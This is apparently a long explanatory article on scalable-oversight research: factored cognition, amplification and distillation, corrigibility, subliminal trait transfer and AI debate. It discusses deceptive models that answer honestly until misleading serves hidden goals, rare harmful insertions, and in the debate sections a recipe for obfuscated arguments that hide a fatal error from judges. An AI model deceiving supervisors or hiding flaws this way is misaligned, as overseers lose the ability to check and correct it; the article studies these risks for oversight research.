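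Ought hoped to try deeper trees and claims about whole collections of books. In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later ones. Ought turned to Elicit, an AI research assistant, and to arguing that developers should supervise a system's reasoning process instead of its outcomes. When someone later asked on the Effective Altruism Forum who was still working on factored cognition, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought named two researchers elsewhere who were interested. He also pointed to machine-learning work that builds up answers from small reasoning steps but isn't called factored cognition.

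### What gets lost with the context

OpenAI's book-summarising project gave people a more natural task. Labellers judged summaries of books they had not read. The summaries preserved much of the books' content. Wu and colleagues report that a second model could answer questions about the books from the summaries alone, with competitive results on NarrativeQA, a standard test.

When the model's summaries were worse than human ones, they were often less coherent and read like lists of events. Splitting a book into passages contributes to this because the significance of an event may depend on chapters that the summariser cannot see. In a mystery, the summary of an early passage may leave out a clue that looks trivial until the ending. The model also misread passages in isolation. In *Pride and Prejudice*, one character asks for another's hand in a dance, and the model took this for a marriage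 proposal.

Ought's judges ran into the same problem with the film reviews. A reviewer had described some activists as "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, and an expert used these words to argue that the film was about high-school students. Details elsewhere in the review showed that the activists were older, including one who had graduated from college, but no short quotation could correct the impression. The rules limited quotations to about 200 characters, while a review could run to 5,000. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing what makes a film innovative without ever calling it innovative, so no single sentence supports the claim.

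Ought suggested using larger trees and letting the second expert explain the problem in words, but did not test either remedy. Christiano and colleagues address lost context differently. Their model reads all of the background material, and only the supervisor is limited to small parts of it. A subquestion about the activists' ages could therefore go to a model that had read the whole review. This works if the supervisor thinks to ask and the model answers honestly, but the supervisor must rely on the model for the part of the review they cannot see.

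Wei Dai worried that supervisors who see only small inputs would lose much of the common sense and moral understanding that made it worth having a person in the role. Inputs are kept small for safety, because a long document from a capable AI system could contain something that confuses or manipulates the reader, and developers can vet short messages more thoroughly. But people's good judgement mostly works on whole situations. Someone who reads an entire exchange may notice that an adviser is steering a client towards a bad deal, whereas someone who sees one sentence at a time can only apply a rule to each.

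Tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words, makes this worse. An experienced engineer may look at a transit plan and sense that it will fail. Amplification does not require the engineer to explain why, since the model can learn from the engineer's answers without a stated rule. But the engineer's judgement may depend on seeing the whole plan, and in amplification no supervisor sees all of it. Giving supervisors larger pieces would preserve more of this judgement but make them easier to manipulate. None of the experiments with people has measured that trade-off.

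### When the model proposes the split

Christiano and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable model might eventually choose the subquestions too. In most of the relevant experiments since then, a model has split the work and a person has checked or completed the pieces. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and others had a language model divide its solutions to programming problems into parts so that people could find and fix the faults. Programming suits this approach because tests can show whether the repaired solution works.

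Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried decomposition on a wider range of questions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. Crowdworkers answered the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 80% and could override its other answers. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. Xu and colleagues used this method only on questions where the model was least confident to begin with.

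Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, 18 on expert-level academic questions and 10 on questions that required searching for facts. It fell by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures come from few questions. The science set contributed only about 15, and the researchers put some of those aside for calibration. The model passed just 0.5% of subtasks to people for the long passages, so human answers probably contributed little to the largest gain. Across the whole collection, combining the results with the model's own answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.2%, a difference the study was too small to detect reliably.

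Splitting did not help on three sets of questions about deception, in which participants had to decide whether someone, often an AI system, was behaving suspiciously. For a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model created subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was being deceptive, so people could answer every subtask correctly without considering the original question.

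Shi and colleagues tried to fix this in their study of oversight questions. Their model had to state the overall objective first and explain how each subtask served it. It could then split unresolved subtasks further, and the participant reviewed the final answer. Participants were 64.5% accurate with this help and 62.5% accurate without it. But on questions that the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. This comparison was also observational, but participants had few chances to contribute independently. On one large set of questions about culture, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and most participants had none left to answer themselves. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question which tasks can be usefully divided and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when dividing them.

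Neither study trained a model on the results, so neither is a test of amplification as a whole. They do show that the supervisor gives up control over what counts as relevant when a model splits questions in its own way. In the 2018 scheme, a trained predictor also chose most of the subquestions, but it had learned to do so by copying the supervisor, so its choices reflected the supervisor's priorities. When the model's way of splitting questions is its own, the supervisor no longer has to think of good subquestions but must notice when an important one is missing. Ought's judges were bad at this, even when the arguments had only a few steps and a second expert was trying to help them.

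Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose making this division of labour permanent. They doubt that people can split very complex tasks, so a highly capable planning model does it. A human-level AI solves and judges each piece, and developers regularly retrain it on people's feedback so that it keeps up with changes in human values. The planner combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward is

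$$R + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n,$$

where $R$ is the program's score for the complete solution and $r_i$ is the human-level AI's score for piece $i$.

This sum does not measure whether the complete solution respects human values. Mai and colleagues give the example of booking a restaurant for a group, which they split into asking each person for their preferences, finding a restaurant that suits everyone and reserving a table. A planner could combine these pieces sensibly, or it could reserve a table at every restaurant anyone mentioned and only then look for one they all like. Each piece is acceptable in both cases. The proposal relies on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation, the hypothesis that a planner rewarded for acceptable pieces will also learn to combine them acceptably. They present no experiments and say that researchers need to measure how far this holds.

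They suggest limiting how the planner may combine pieces, or having the human-level AI judge a summary of the complete solution. They also warn against making the pieces too simple, because the complexity then moves into how the planner combines them, which nobody checks. This warning conflicts with the original aim of factored cognition, which was to make each piece as small and self-contained as possible. Relying on a program to check correctness is a further limitation, since no program could check a transit comparison.

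## Whether distillation keeps the model trustworthy

Even a supervisor who splits a question well has to rely on the answers to its parts. In amplification, a model trained in earlier rounds gives those answers, so the scheme works only if the model that a trustworthy team trains is also trustworthy. A trustworthy model here is one that tries to help the supervisor and does not deceive them, though it may make mistakes.

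### The argument by induction

Christiano's case for trusting the helpers is an induction. If the first model is trustworthy and each round of training preserves that property, every later model is trustworthy too. Writing $T(X)$ for "$X$ is trustworthy", each round has to establish

$$T(X_k) \;\Rightarrow\; T(\text{Amplify}^H(X_k)) \;\Rightarrow\; T(X_{k+1}).$$

The first model learns to copy answers that $H$ gives without help. $H$ can check such answers, and a model this weak can do little damage.

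The left arrow, the amplification step, requires a trustworthy person and trustworthy copies. It also requires that $H$ combine the replies without producing a result nobody intended, that no reply confuse or manipulate $H$, and that an occasional bad reply not spoil the whole answer.

In the distillation step (the right arrow), $X_{k+1}$ is trained only on questions and final answers, but it has to behave as the team would on questions that never came up in training. The team's one advantage as supervisor is that it is slightly more capable than the model it is training, so it may be able to catch that model's mistakes. With direct human feedback, this advantage disappears once the model becomes more capable than the person, but amplification is supposed to renew it every round.

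If one round fails, the argument gives no support to any later round.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer rests on five levels of splitting, with three subquestions each time, so that there are $3^5 = 243$ subanswers at the bottom. Suppose also that each subanswer is right 99% of the time, that errors are independent, that the final answer needs every one of them, and that nobody makes a mistake in combining them. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement. The chance that the final answer is right is

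$$0.99^{243} \approx 0.09.$$

A model that is 99% reliable on small questions would therefore be right about 9% of the time on the large one.

For most real questions, one wrong reply probably does less harm. A wrong passenger count for one minor station may not change which transit plan is better, and $H$ can check some of the replies. But a deceptive helper can choose the wrong reply that does the most damage, so it is safer to assume that one dishonest reply can corrupt every answer that depends on it.

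The usual remedy for unreliable parts is to use several of each. If $H$ puts every bottom-level question to three independent copies and takes the majority answer, a subanswer is wrong only when at least two copies err together, which happens with probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

The final answer is then right about 93% of the time.

However, copies of one model do not make mistakes independently, because they share weights and training data. Voting among three sampled replies can remove mistakes that the model makes only sometimes, but if the model has learned something false, all three copies will tend to repeat it. If half of the 1% error rate comes from mistakes common to all three copies, majority voting gives the right final answer about 29% of the time instead of 93%.

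### Reliability amplification

Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for the task of reducing a model's failure rate. His proposal adds discussion to the vote. Three copies of the model talk for a while, and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random from those with the most votes. Many questions have several good answers, so without discussion, three sensible copies might propose three different transit plans, and none would get a majority.

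Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a copy behaves badly. The chance that at least two of the three do so is about $3\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible if $\varepsilon$ is small. The chance that exactly one does so is about $3\varepsilon$. If the group then chose a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be $\varepsilon$. Any gain comes entirely from the good copies recognising a good proposal. If they always do, a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%.

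The copies cannot always succeed. If 99 of 100 possible answers are good and the good copies cannot tell which one is bad, the failure rate stays at 1%. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others can also propose something whose flaw they will miss. In a task with many steps, the winning proposal may be the start of a plan that only its author understands, and the group would then depend on that copy for the rest of the task. Christiano answered that the copies must agree on a joint plan that any of them could continue.

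Voting also costs ability, since the copies spend time arguing that they could have spent on the question. Suppose each round of ordinary amplification raises ability by $\Delta'$ and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, while each round of voting lowers ability by $\Delta$ and divides the failure rate by $R$. Alternating the two can improve both ability and reliability only if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

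For example, if amplification triples the failure rate and voting divides it by nine, one round of voting offsets two rounds of amplification. Those two rounds must then add more ability than the voting removes. Christiano thought this condition plausible but far from certain, and he accepted that cascading failures could be fatal to the approach if reliability amplification worked badly.

### Security amplification

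Voting raises the failure rate on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If each copy independently fails 60% of the time on a question, a majority of three fails about 65% of the time. An attacker would look for such questions, and so might a training process that searches for high scores. Christiano's second repair, security amplification, is meant to make them harder to find. He wanted each round to multiply the difficulty of an attack, because adding a fixed amount would take too many rounds.

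His candidate method was *meta-execution*, in which no copy of the model reads the whole input. Suppose the model fails whenever its input contains the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy would receive a single word and answer questions about it. Other copies would work with descriptions such as "the sentence made of these words", without receiving the words themselves. They would also vary their phrasing at random, so that an attacker could not easily make one of them produce the phrase. The same idea applies to an argument that is more persuasive than it should be. A copy would judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, using as little information as possible about their content.

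Security amplification can remove weaknesses the model inherited from people, but not those the learning process adds. It also needs a starting model that is already fairly hard to fool. Christiano later noted that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

He also paid people to find problems with the scheme. In the results of *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he awarded Wei Dai $5,000 for points about how hard it is to learn piece by piece how to help a person and leave them in control. A commenter called eric_langlois received $3,000 for criticizing security amplification. The criticism was that restricting what each copy sees protects the copies but not the system, because copies that pass messages to one another can together carry out any computer program.

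### Why a correctable model might stay correctable

Christiano thought each round of the induction needed to preserve much less than the supervisor's exact values. Requiring exact preservation would make the induction very fragile. His essay *Corrigibility* (2017) describes an agent as corrigible if, among other things, it helps people find and correct mistakes in the AI they have built, keeps them informed about what it does and leaves them in control.

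Suppose a model underestimates how much the supervisor minds disruption from construction. If it pursues its own version of the supervisor's values, it has a reason to build that version into its successor. But if it is trying to help the supervisor, it can predict that the supervisor would want the mistake corrected, even if it cannot identify the mistake. Christiano inferred that a sufficiently corrigible model would tend to become more corrigible. He compared its path to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm, rather than the usual picture of walking along a balance beam.

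He also expected the necessary knowledge to be easy to learn. A model does not need a detailed picture of someone's values to predict that they would object to being lied to, or would want a robot to stop when they press its off switch. More capable models should be better at such predictions.

For amplification, this would mean that a team's values could drift a little in each round without breaking the induction, as long as the team kept trying to correct the drift. Developers could then focus on preventing the larger failures that would stop the team from trying.

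Christiano described the argument as informal and conceded that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility, so developers need a design in which the likely changes are harmless. He also conceded that a model that learns corrigibility from examples may fail on unfamiliar inputs, so learned corrigibility cannot be the only protection against such failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on AI risk, also worried that a model might seem corrigible while weak and then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the model reasoned and would not be a principle that it reconsidered.

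The argument describes what happens to a model that already wants to help, but it gives little reason to expect that training on a team's answers will produce such a model. A later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), distinguishes two foundations of Christiano's programme: the intuition that people could build agents that do only what their supervisors would want, and the algorithms meant to build them. Someone could accept the intuition and still doubt that amplification is a way to build such agents.

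### Whether trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole

Yudkowsky summarised his objections to amplification in 2018. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the summary with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky warned that his objections might rest on a misunderstanding of the scheme.

One objection to the amplification step comes from Yudkowsky, who borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined someone in a room who writes good replies to Chinese messages by following written rules, but understands no Chinese. Yudkowsky pointed out that this person also cannot express a preference about what to order in a restaurant, because they do not know that the conversation is about food. Similarly, if thousands of good people each carry out a few steps of a program that none of them understands, their goodness has no influence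 on what the program does. This is true even if they are free to depart from the rules, because none of them knows which departures would help.

Amplification risks solving problems through a process that nobody involved understands, because each person in the tree works briefly and sees little. Yudkowsky asked how people who have only a day each, long enough for them to learn algebra, would together invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. Either some of them understand the method, which seems to take longer than a day, or the group arrives at it without any of them understanding the process. In the second case, nobody could tell whether the method was being put to good or bad use.

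Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy whole. He argued that systems become untrustworthy because something inside them is searching for outcomes nobody wanted. He proposed to start with weak agents that do not search in this way, combine them without introducing such a search, and repeat. $H$ would introduce one by, for example, asking thousands of copies for transit plans and keeping whichever plan the reviewers scored highest. Even if every participant were honest, this procedure would favour plans that exploit the reviewers' mistakes. Christiano accepted that amplification fails if such searches are the only way to gain ability.

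Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be split into parts. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which his predictions and Yudkowsky's differed, then testing them. The experiments with relay programmers and film reviews did not settle it, because they hardly tested deep trees and used no trained model.

### Copying the behaviour and nothing else

Yudkowsky's objection to the distillation step starts from an idea he found attractive in Christiano's proposal, that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. Such an imitation would avoid what Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem, in which developers can check that a system does X but not that it does only X. For example, they might train a model to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, scoring each program by running it. A program could solve the cube and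 get a perfect score even if it also switched the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals.

Trained models imitate people only approximately, and Yudkowsky argued that safety depends on what kind of approximation they learn. A model that behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower would probably be safe, but one that people could not distinguish from Christiano might not be, because it could have any flaw that people cannot detect.

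Rare flaws are especially hard to remove by comparing a model with a person. Yudkowsky imagined a dishonest model that predicts a person's messages almost perfectly but gives a one-in-a-million chance to harmful messages of its own choosing. A million comparisons with real messages shift the odds against this model by a factor of only $e$, or about 2.7, and reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million. In his example, each comparison takes a day of somebody's work. If a large system gave the model a billion chances to insert a harmful message, about a thousand would get through. Christiano thought that, under plausible assumptions, better statistical methods could catch each bad model with a small, roughly fixed number of comparisons.

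Yudkowsky also objected to the first step of the induction. He argued that imitating a person exactly takes more ability than the person has, just as someone imitating a pocket calculator without pencil and paper would need the calculator's abilities in addition to their own. Developers would therefore need a very capable system before the first round of imitation, with no amplified supervisor to make it trustworthy.

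Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his approach did not rely on it. He hoped to solve the problem in two other ways:

- **Informed oversight.** A more capable overseer examines the model's reasoning as well as its output, perhaps with the help of a second model that shares its weights and learns to explain it. The overseer can then detect an action that the model chose for a harmful side effect.
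- **Better worst-case performance.** Developers look for situations in which the model would behave badly, prove that there are none, or understand its internal workings well enough to see why it would not.

His imitations would make plenty of mistakes, but he hoped to train them so that losing ability did not also make them less trustworthy. He thought both problems were hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

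Under these replies, the supervisor and the helpers must be able to recognise a bad motive inside the model they are training, as well as ask good subquestions and combine the answers. The 2018 experiments did not test this ability, because the system trained $X$ only on final answers.

The exchange ended without agreement. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a trustworthy powerful AI unless its developers already had one. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties but thought other approaches would face them too.

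### Imitation, reward and goals of the model's own

Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly discussed imitation, but the distillation step can also use rewards. The two methods respond differently to the supervisor's mistakes. If a team gives a bad answer 1% of the time, a model that imitates it perfectly will do the same. If the model is trained with rewards instead, a supervisor who misjudges 1% of cases at random changes an action's average score by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. A clearly bad action will still score badly, so training will discourage it.

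Rewards are therefore better at removing random lapses, but they magnify systematic misjudgements that an imitator would only reproduce.

Neither method directly controls the model's goals. Training adjusts a model according to its outputs, and many different internal processes could produce the same outputs on the training questions. A model might answer well because its goal is to help, or because it has a different goal and answering well keeps developers from changing it. Christiano acknowledged this danger for training with rewards, writing that "optimization for X is liable to produce a Y-optimizer". Imitation does not clearly avoid the danger, because people make plans and pursue goals. A model that predicts them well may have learned to plan, and its plans need not serve their goals.

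Splitting questions carefully gives the supervisor little protection here. The model that Christiano and colleagues describe may solve problems in its own way, so $H$'s sensible steps are no evidence about the steps inside $X$. A model with its own goals could give honest subanswers for many rounds and mislead $H$ only on a particular question where doing so served those goals. Nobody has observed this in amplification, but nobody seems to have published a full run on a language model, so there has been little opportunity to observe it.

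### What distillation passes on

More recently, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that nobody can see in that data. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any reply that referred to the trait and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it showed a preference for owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) recounts that the effect also appeared when the teacher had acquired its trait through training instead of an instruction.

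A supervisor who read every sequence would have seen only numbers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that filtering data by its meaning may not be enough to control which traits a student inherits. Checking the answers that $X$ trains on during distillation may therefore not be enough to keep it trustworthy.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. Amplification could easily meet this condition, because $X$ learns from a team of its own copies. The predictor $H'$ writes the final answers, which might block some of the transfer, but developers would probably build $H'$ and $X$ from the same language model.

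Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, shifts its behaviour in a particular direction. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers the student would be trained on, the trait barely transferred. Removing the corresponding change from a trained student eliminated over half of the effect. The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. In one model, steering towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change the stated favourite animal, and students did not learn those preferences. Different models represent concepts differently, which would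 explain why the effect rarely passes from one kind of model to another.

The effect is also fragile. Blank and colleagues found it only when they trained the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), as did Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than training the whole model. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues tested a preference for wolves. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its replies. After training, it did so in 50.4% at rank 32 but only 22.0% at rank 256. The rank 32 figure fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

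However, the effect may not be specific to LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also cites work in which a hidden trait reached the student through the selection of existing data, none of it written by the teacher. But it cites other studies that found the original effect brittle.

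In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose. The results are therefore evidence about whether an existing flaw can survive distillation unseen. They don't test Yudkowsky's concern that distillation creates new goals. The traits were also mostly harmless preferences, and good dispositions might transfer in the same way. Still, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says a student would probably inherit malicious traits from a teacher trained to have them.

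That review also points out that subliminal learning concerns a single round of distillation, unlike model collapse, in which models get worse over many rounds of training on data from earlier models. Amplification also has many rounds, but a supervisor contributes to each one. None of these experiments included such a supervisor, and they don't show whether a hidden trait would fade or grow over successive rounds.

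## Whether a false argument can always be refuted

Debate doesn't require anyone to trust the debaters, but it does require an honest debater to be able to refute a false argument. The PSPACE theorem guarantees this only for debaters with unlimited computation. Real debaters have limited computation, so a dishonest one might win with an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find in a reasonable time.

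### The physics debates at OpenAI

This problem arose in the OpenAI project in which people played the debaters. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates on physics questions, such as how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. The debaters knew more physics than the judges, whom the researchers recruited online. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the harder debate questions would be too difficult for the judge to answer alone.

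Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules. For instance, when debaters had to give probabilities, declaring the better forecast the winner rewarded overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. The researchers therefore scored forecasts by how strongly the outcome favoured one over the other. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so the honest debater scores better on average.

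After every change, a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Irving and others had already pointed out that the best play in a debate might take too much computation. The new observation was that people could create this problem on purpose, in ordinary language and on ordinary physics questions.

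### Knowing that a conclusion is false without finding the flaw

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and no factor above X. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her two arguments must be false, but he can't tell which. If he could reliably tell which, he could repeat the process with smaller and smaller ranges and factor the number.

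Alice can give the same reply to Bob. His case rests on a proof that the quick test works, and she can say that the proof contains a mistake she has not located. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error somewhere. Every step of Bob's argument is correct, and so are almost all of Alice's. The judge would have to check a large share of the steps to tell the arguments apart, so the debate would not save the judge any work.

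Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would trouble a real debate. Bob could point out that his proof is short enough for Alice to have found any mistake in it, whereas nobody expects to find a factor of RSA-2048. The physics debates lacked this contrast because the honest arguments were also long and could fail at many points. One honest argument had around 30 steps, and less than half of it was written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any single step was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

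An expert may sense that something is wrong with an argument without being able to show it. Barnes told Filan that a mechanics argument might look fishy to her because energy arguments are generally simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge who knows no physics has no reason to accept "this approach feels messy" as a rebuttal.

The evidence for all this is thin. Barnes said in the same interview that she and her colleagues had not robustly shown in experiments that the tactic works. They had written several such arguments and concluded from reading them that a practised debater could probably produce them at will. They had not systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws. There is more reason to believe that the problem can arise than that it arises often.

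### A recipe for hiding an error

To defend a false answer, a debater can look for a subclaim that would be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say and help the case if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way, repeating the process until they are either defending something true or have collected enough false premises to prove anything.

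Barnes and Christiano give an exact version in formal logic. The statement $A \Rightarrow F$ ("if $A$, then $F$") is false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false. Alice wants to defend a false statement $F$. She picks an $A$ with a 50% chance of being true and claims both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which.

She now picks two more statements, $B$ and $C$, each with a 50% chance of being true. She supports $A$ with $B \Rightarrow A$ and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$. She supports $A \Rightarrow F$ in the same way, using $C$. That makes four claims, and in every case exactly one is false:

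| If | the false claim is |
|---|---|
| $A$ is true and $C$ is true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ is true and $C$ is false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ is false and $B$ is true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ is false and $B$ is false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |

Each further round doubles the number of claims and still leaves one false. After ten rounds, 1,023 of the 1,024 claims are true, and a debater who does not know whether the chosen statements are true can do no better than pick a claim at random.

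### How much debate loses

The original hope was that debaters could vouch for arguments far too long for anyone to write out, as long as a person could follow each step. In theory, cross-examining earlier copies of the debaters extended debate's reach beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class. Barnes and Christiano now call this hope overly optimistic. They think that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, judges can trust debate only for problems in MA, the class where a checker using random numbers can verify a written proof of manageable length.

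This matters more because not everything a model knows comes with a short argument. An expert often has good reason to be 90% sure of an answer but can't, in reasonable time, write an argument that would make a layperson 90% sure. The expert's concepts make the reasoning compact, and the expert trusts those concepts because of long experience. A model may similarly rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. In principle, it could defend the rule by debating how well the rule did on each half of the training data, then each quarter, but as Barnes told Filan, a model that learns efficiently will have discarded that information.

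Amplification can fail in a similar way. Suppose $H$ tries to determine whether RSA-2048 is prime by splitting its possible factors into a thousand ranges and asking $X$ whether each range contains a factor. $X$ cannot tell, but "no" is correct for nearly every range, so $X$ answers "no" each time and $H$ concludes that the number is prime. In a reply to a reader, Barnes wrote that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a split that includes questions the model cannot answer. She added that the supervisor cannot always distinguish the resulting tree of questions from a good one without expanding the whole tree.

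Amplification has one advantage over debate, because nobody in it gains from choosing a bad split. $H$ would choose one only by accident, whereas debate gives a losing debater a reason to look for one. That advantage shrinks if developers train $X$ with rewards and let it propose the splits. $X$ could also admit its uncertainty, but $H$ would then have to combine a thousand small doubts. If each answer is 99.9% likely to be right, the conclusion may be sound, or it may be certain that one answer is wrong but unclear which.

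### First repair: write out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by having Alice write out her entire argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and names one step for the supervisor to judge, as in the earlier logic circuit example. Because he can examine every step, he no longer has to guess which half of an unexplored range contains the error. His work grows only slightly faster than the argument's length.

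Doubly-efficient debate is so named because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the supervisor. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the number of questions the supervisor answers does not grow with the length of the argument. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation.

The proof treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer without showing how the answer was produced. Debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say, and the judge consults it by asking a person. The best-known theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail once the computation includes a black box, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues make two provers compete, which recovers strong guarantees.

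People also disagree, so a second version of the protocol allows the oracle's answers to be random. The example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement. If Alice excludes a study, she must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

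This version requires the conclusion to be fairly insensitive to small shifts in opinion. If the probability of a yes changes by at most $\delta$ on every question, the probability that the whole procedure ends in a yes must change by less than $K\delta$, for some fixed $K$. The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$ and does not depend on the length of the argument. That number can still be large. For $K = 1$, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the judge has to measure the raters' agreement to within a fraction of a percentage point. A proof of this kind does not need tight constants, so this figure is not an estimate of how many judgements would be needed in practice.

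The more basic limitation is that someone has to write the argument. A debater who defends a large change to a program would have to document every part of the change in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. That may be worthwhile for a contract, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that single misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But documenting everything gives up the original attraction of debate, that debaters could leave almost all of the argument unspoken.

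### Second repair: make the critic give probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that stay mostly unspoken. They first published the protocol in 2025. Alice is the prover, who splits claims, and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely they are:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
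2. Alice splits the current claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end a person judges a small claim directly.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. Later rounds count for more, and the last one compares Bob's probability with the person's judgement.

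The protocol shifts the burden of finding the flaw from Bob to Alice. In the RSA-2048 example, suppose Alice claims that the smaller prime factor is neither below X nor above X, when it is equally likely to be either. Bob gives each subclaim a 50% chance of being true, and no chance that both are. To gain anything, Alice has to say which 50% is too low. She gains 0.5 if she guesses right and loses 0.5 if she guesses wrong, so on average she gains nothing from an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

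An honest Alice follows the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. Bob must then either stay wrong until a person judges him or change his answer before that, and Alice gains either way. But Bob can escape this if her argument needs every one of its subclaims to be true. Suppose a true claim rests on 100 such subclaims. Bob can call the claim certainly false and still give each subclaim a 99% probability, by saying that exactly one is false and he doesn't know which. Each of those probabilities is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains very little by following any of them.

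Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has $\rho = 100$. An argument that rests on plenty of evidence might have a $\rho$ of 4. If the only arguments Alice can find for a true answer are unstable, she loses on average. The protocol allows this because Bob's objections to her argument are exactly those an honest Bob would make to an obfuscated one, and the protocol can't distinguish the two cases.

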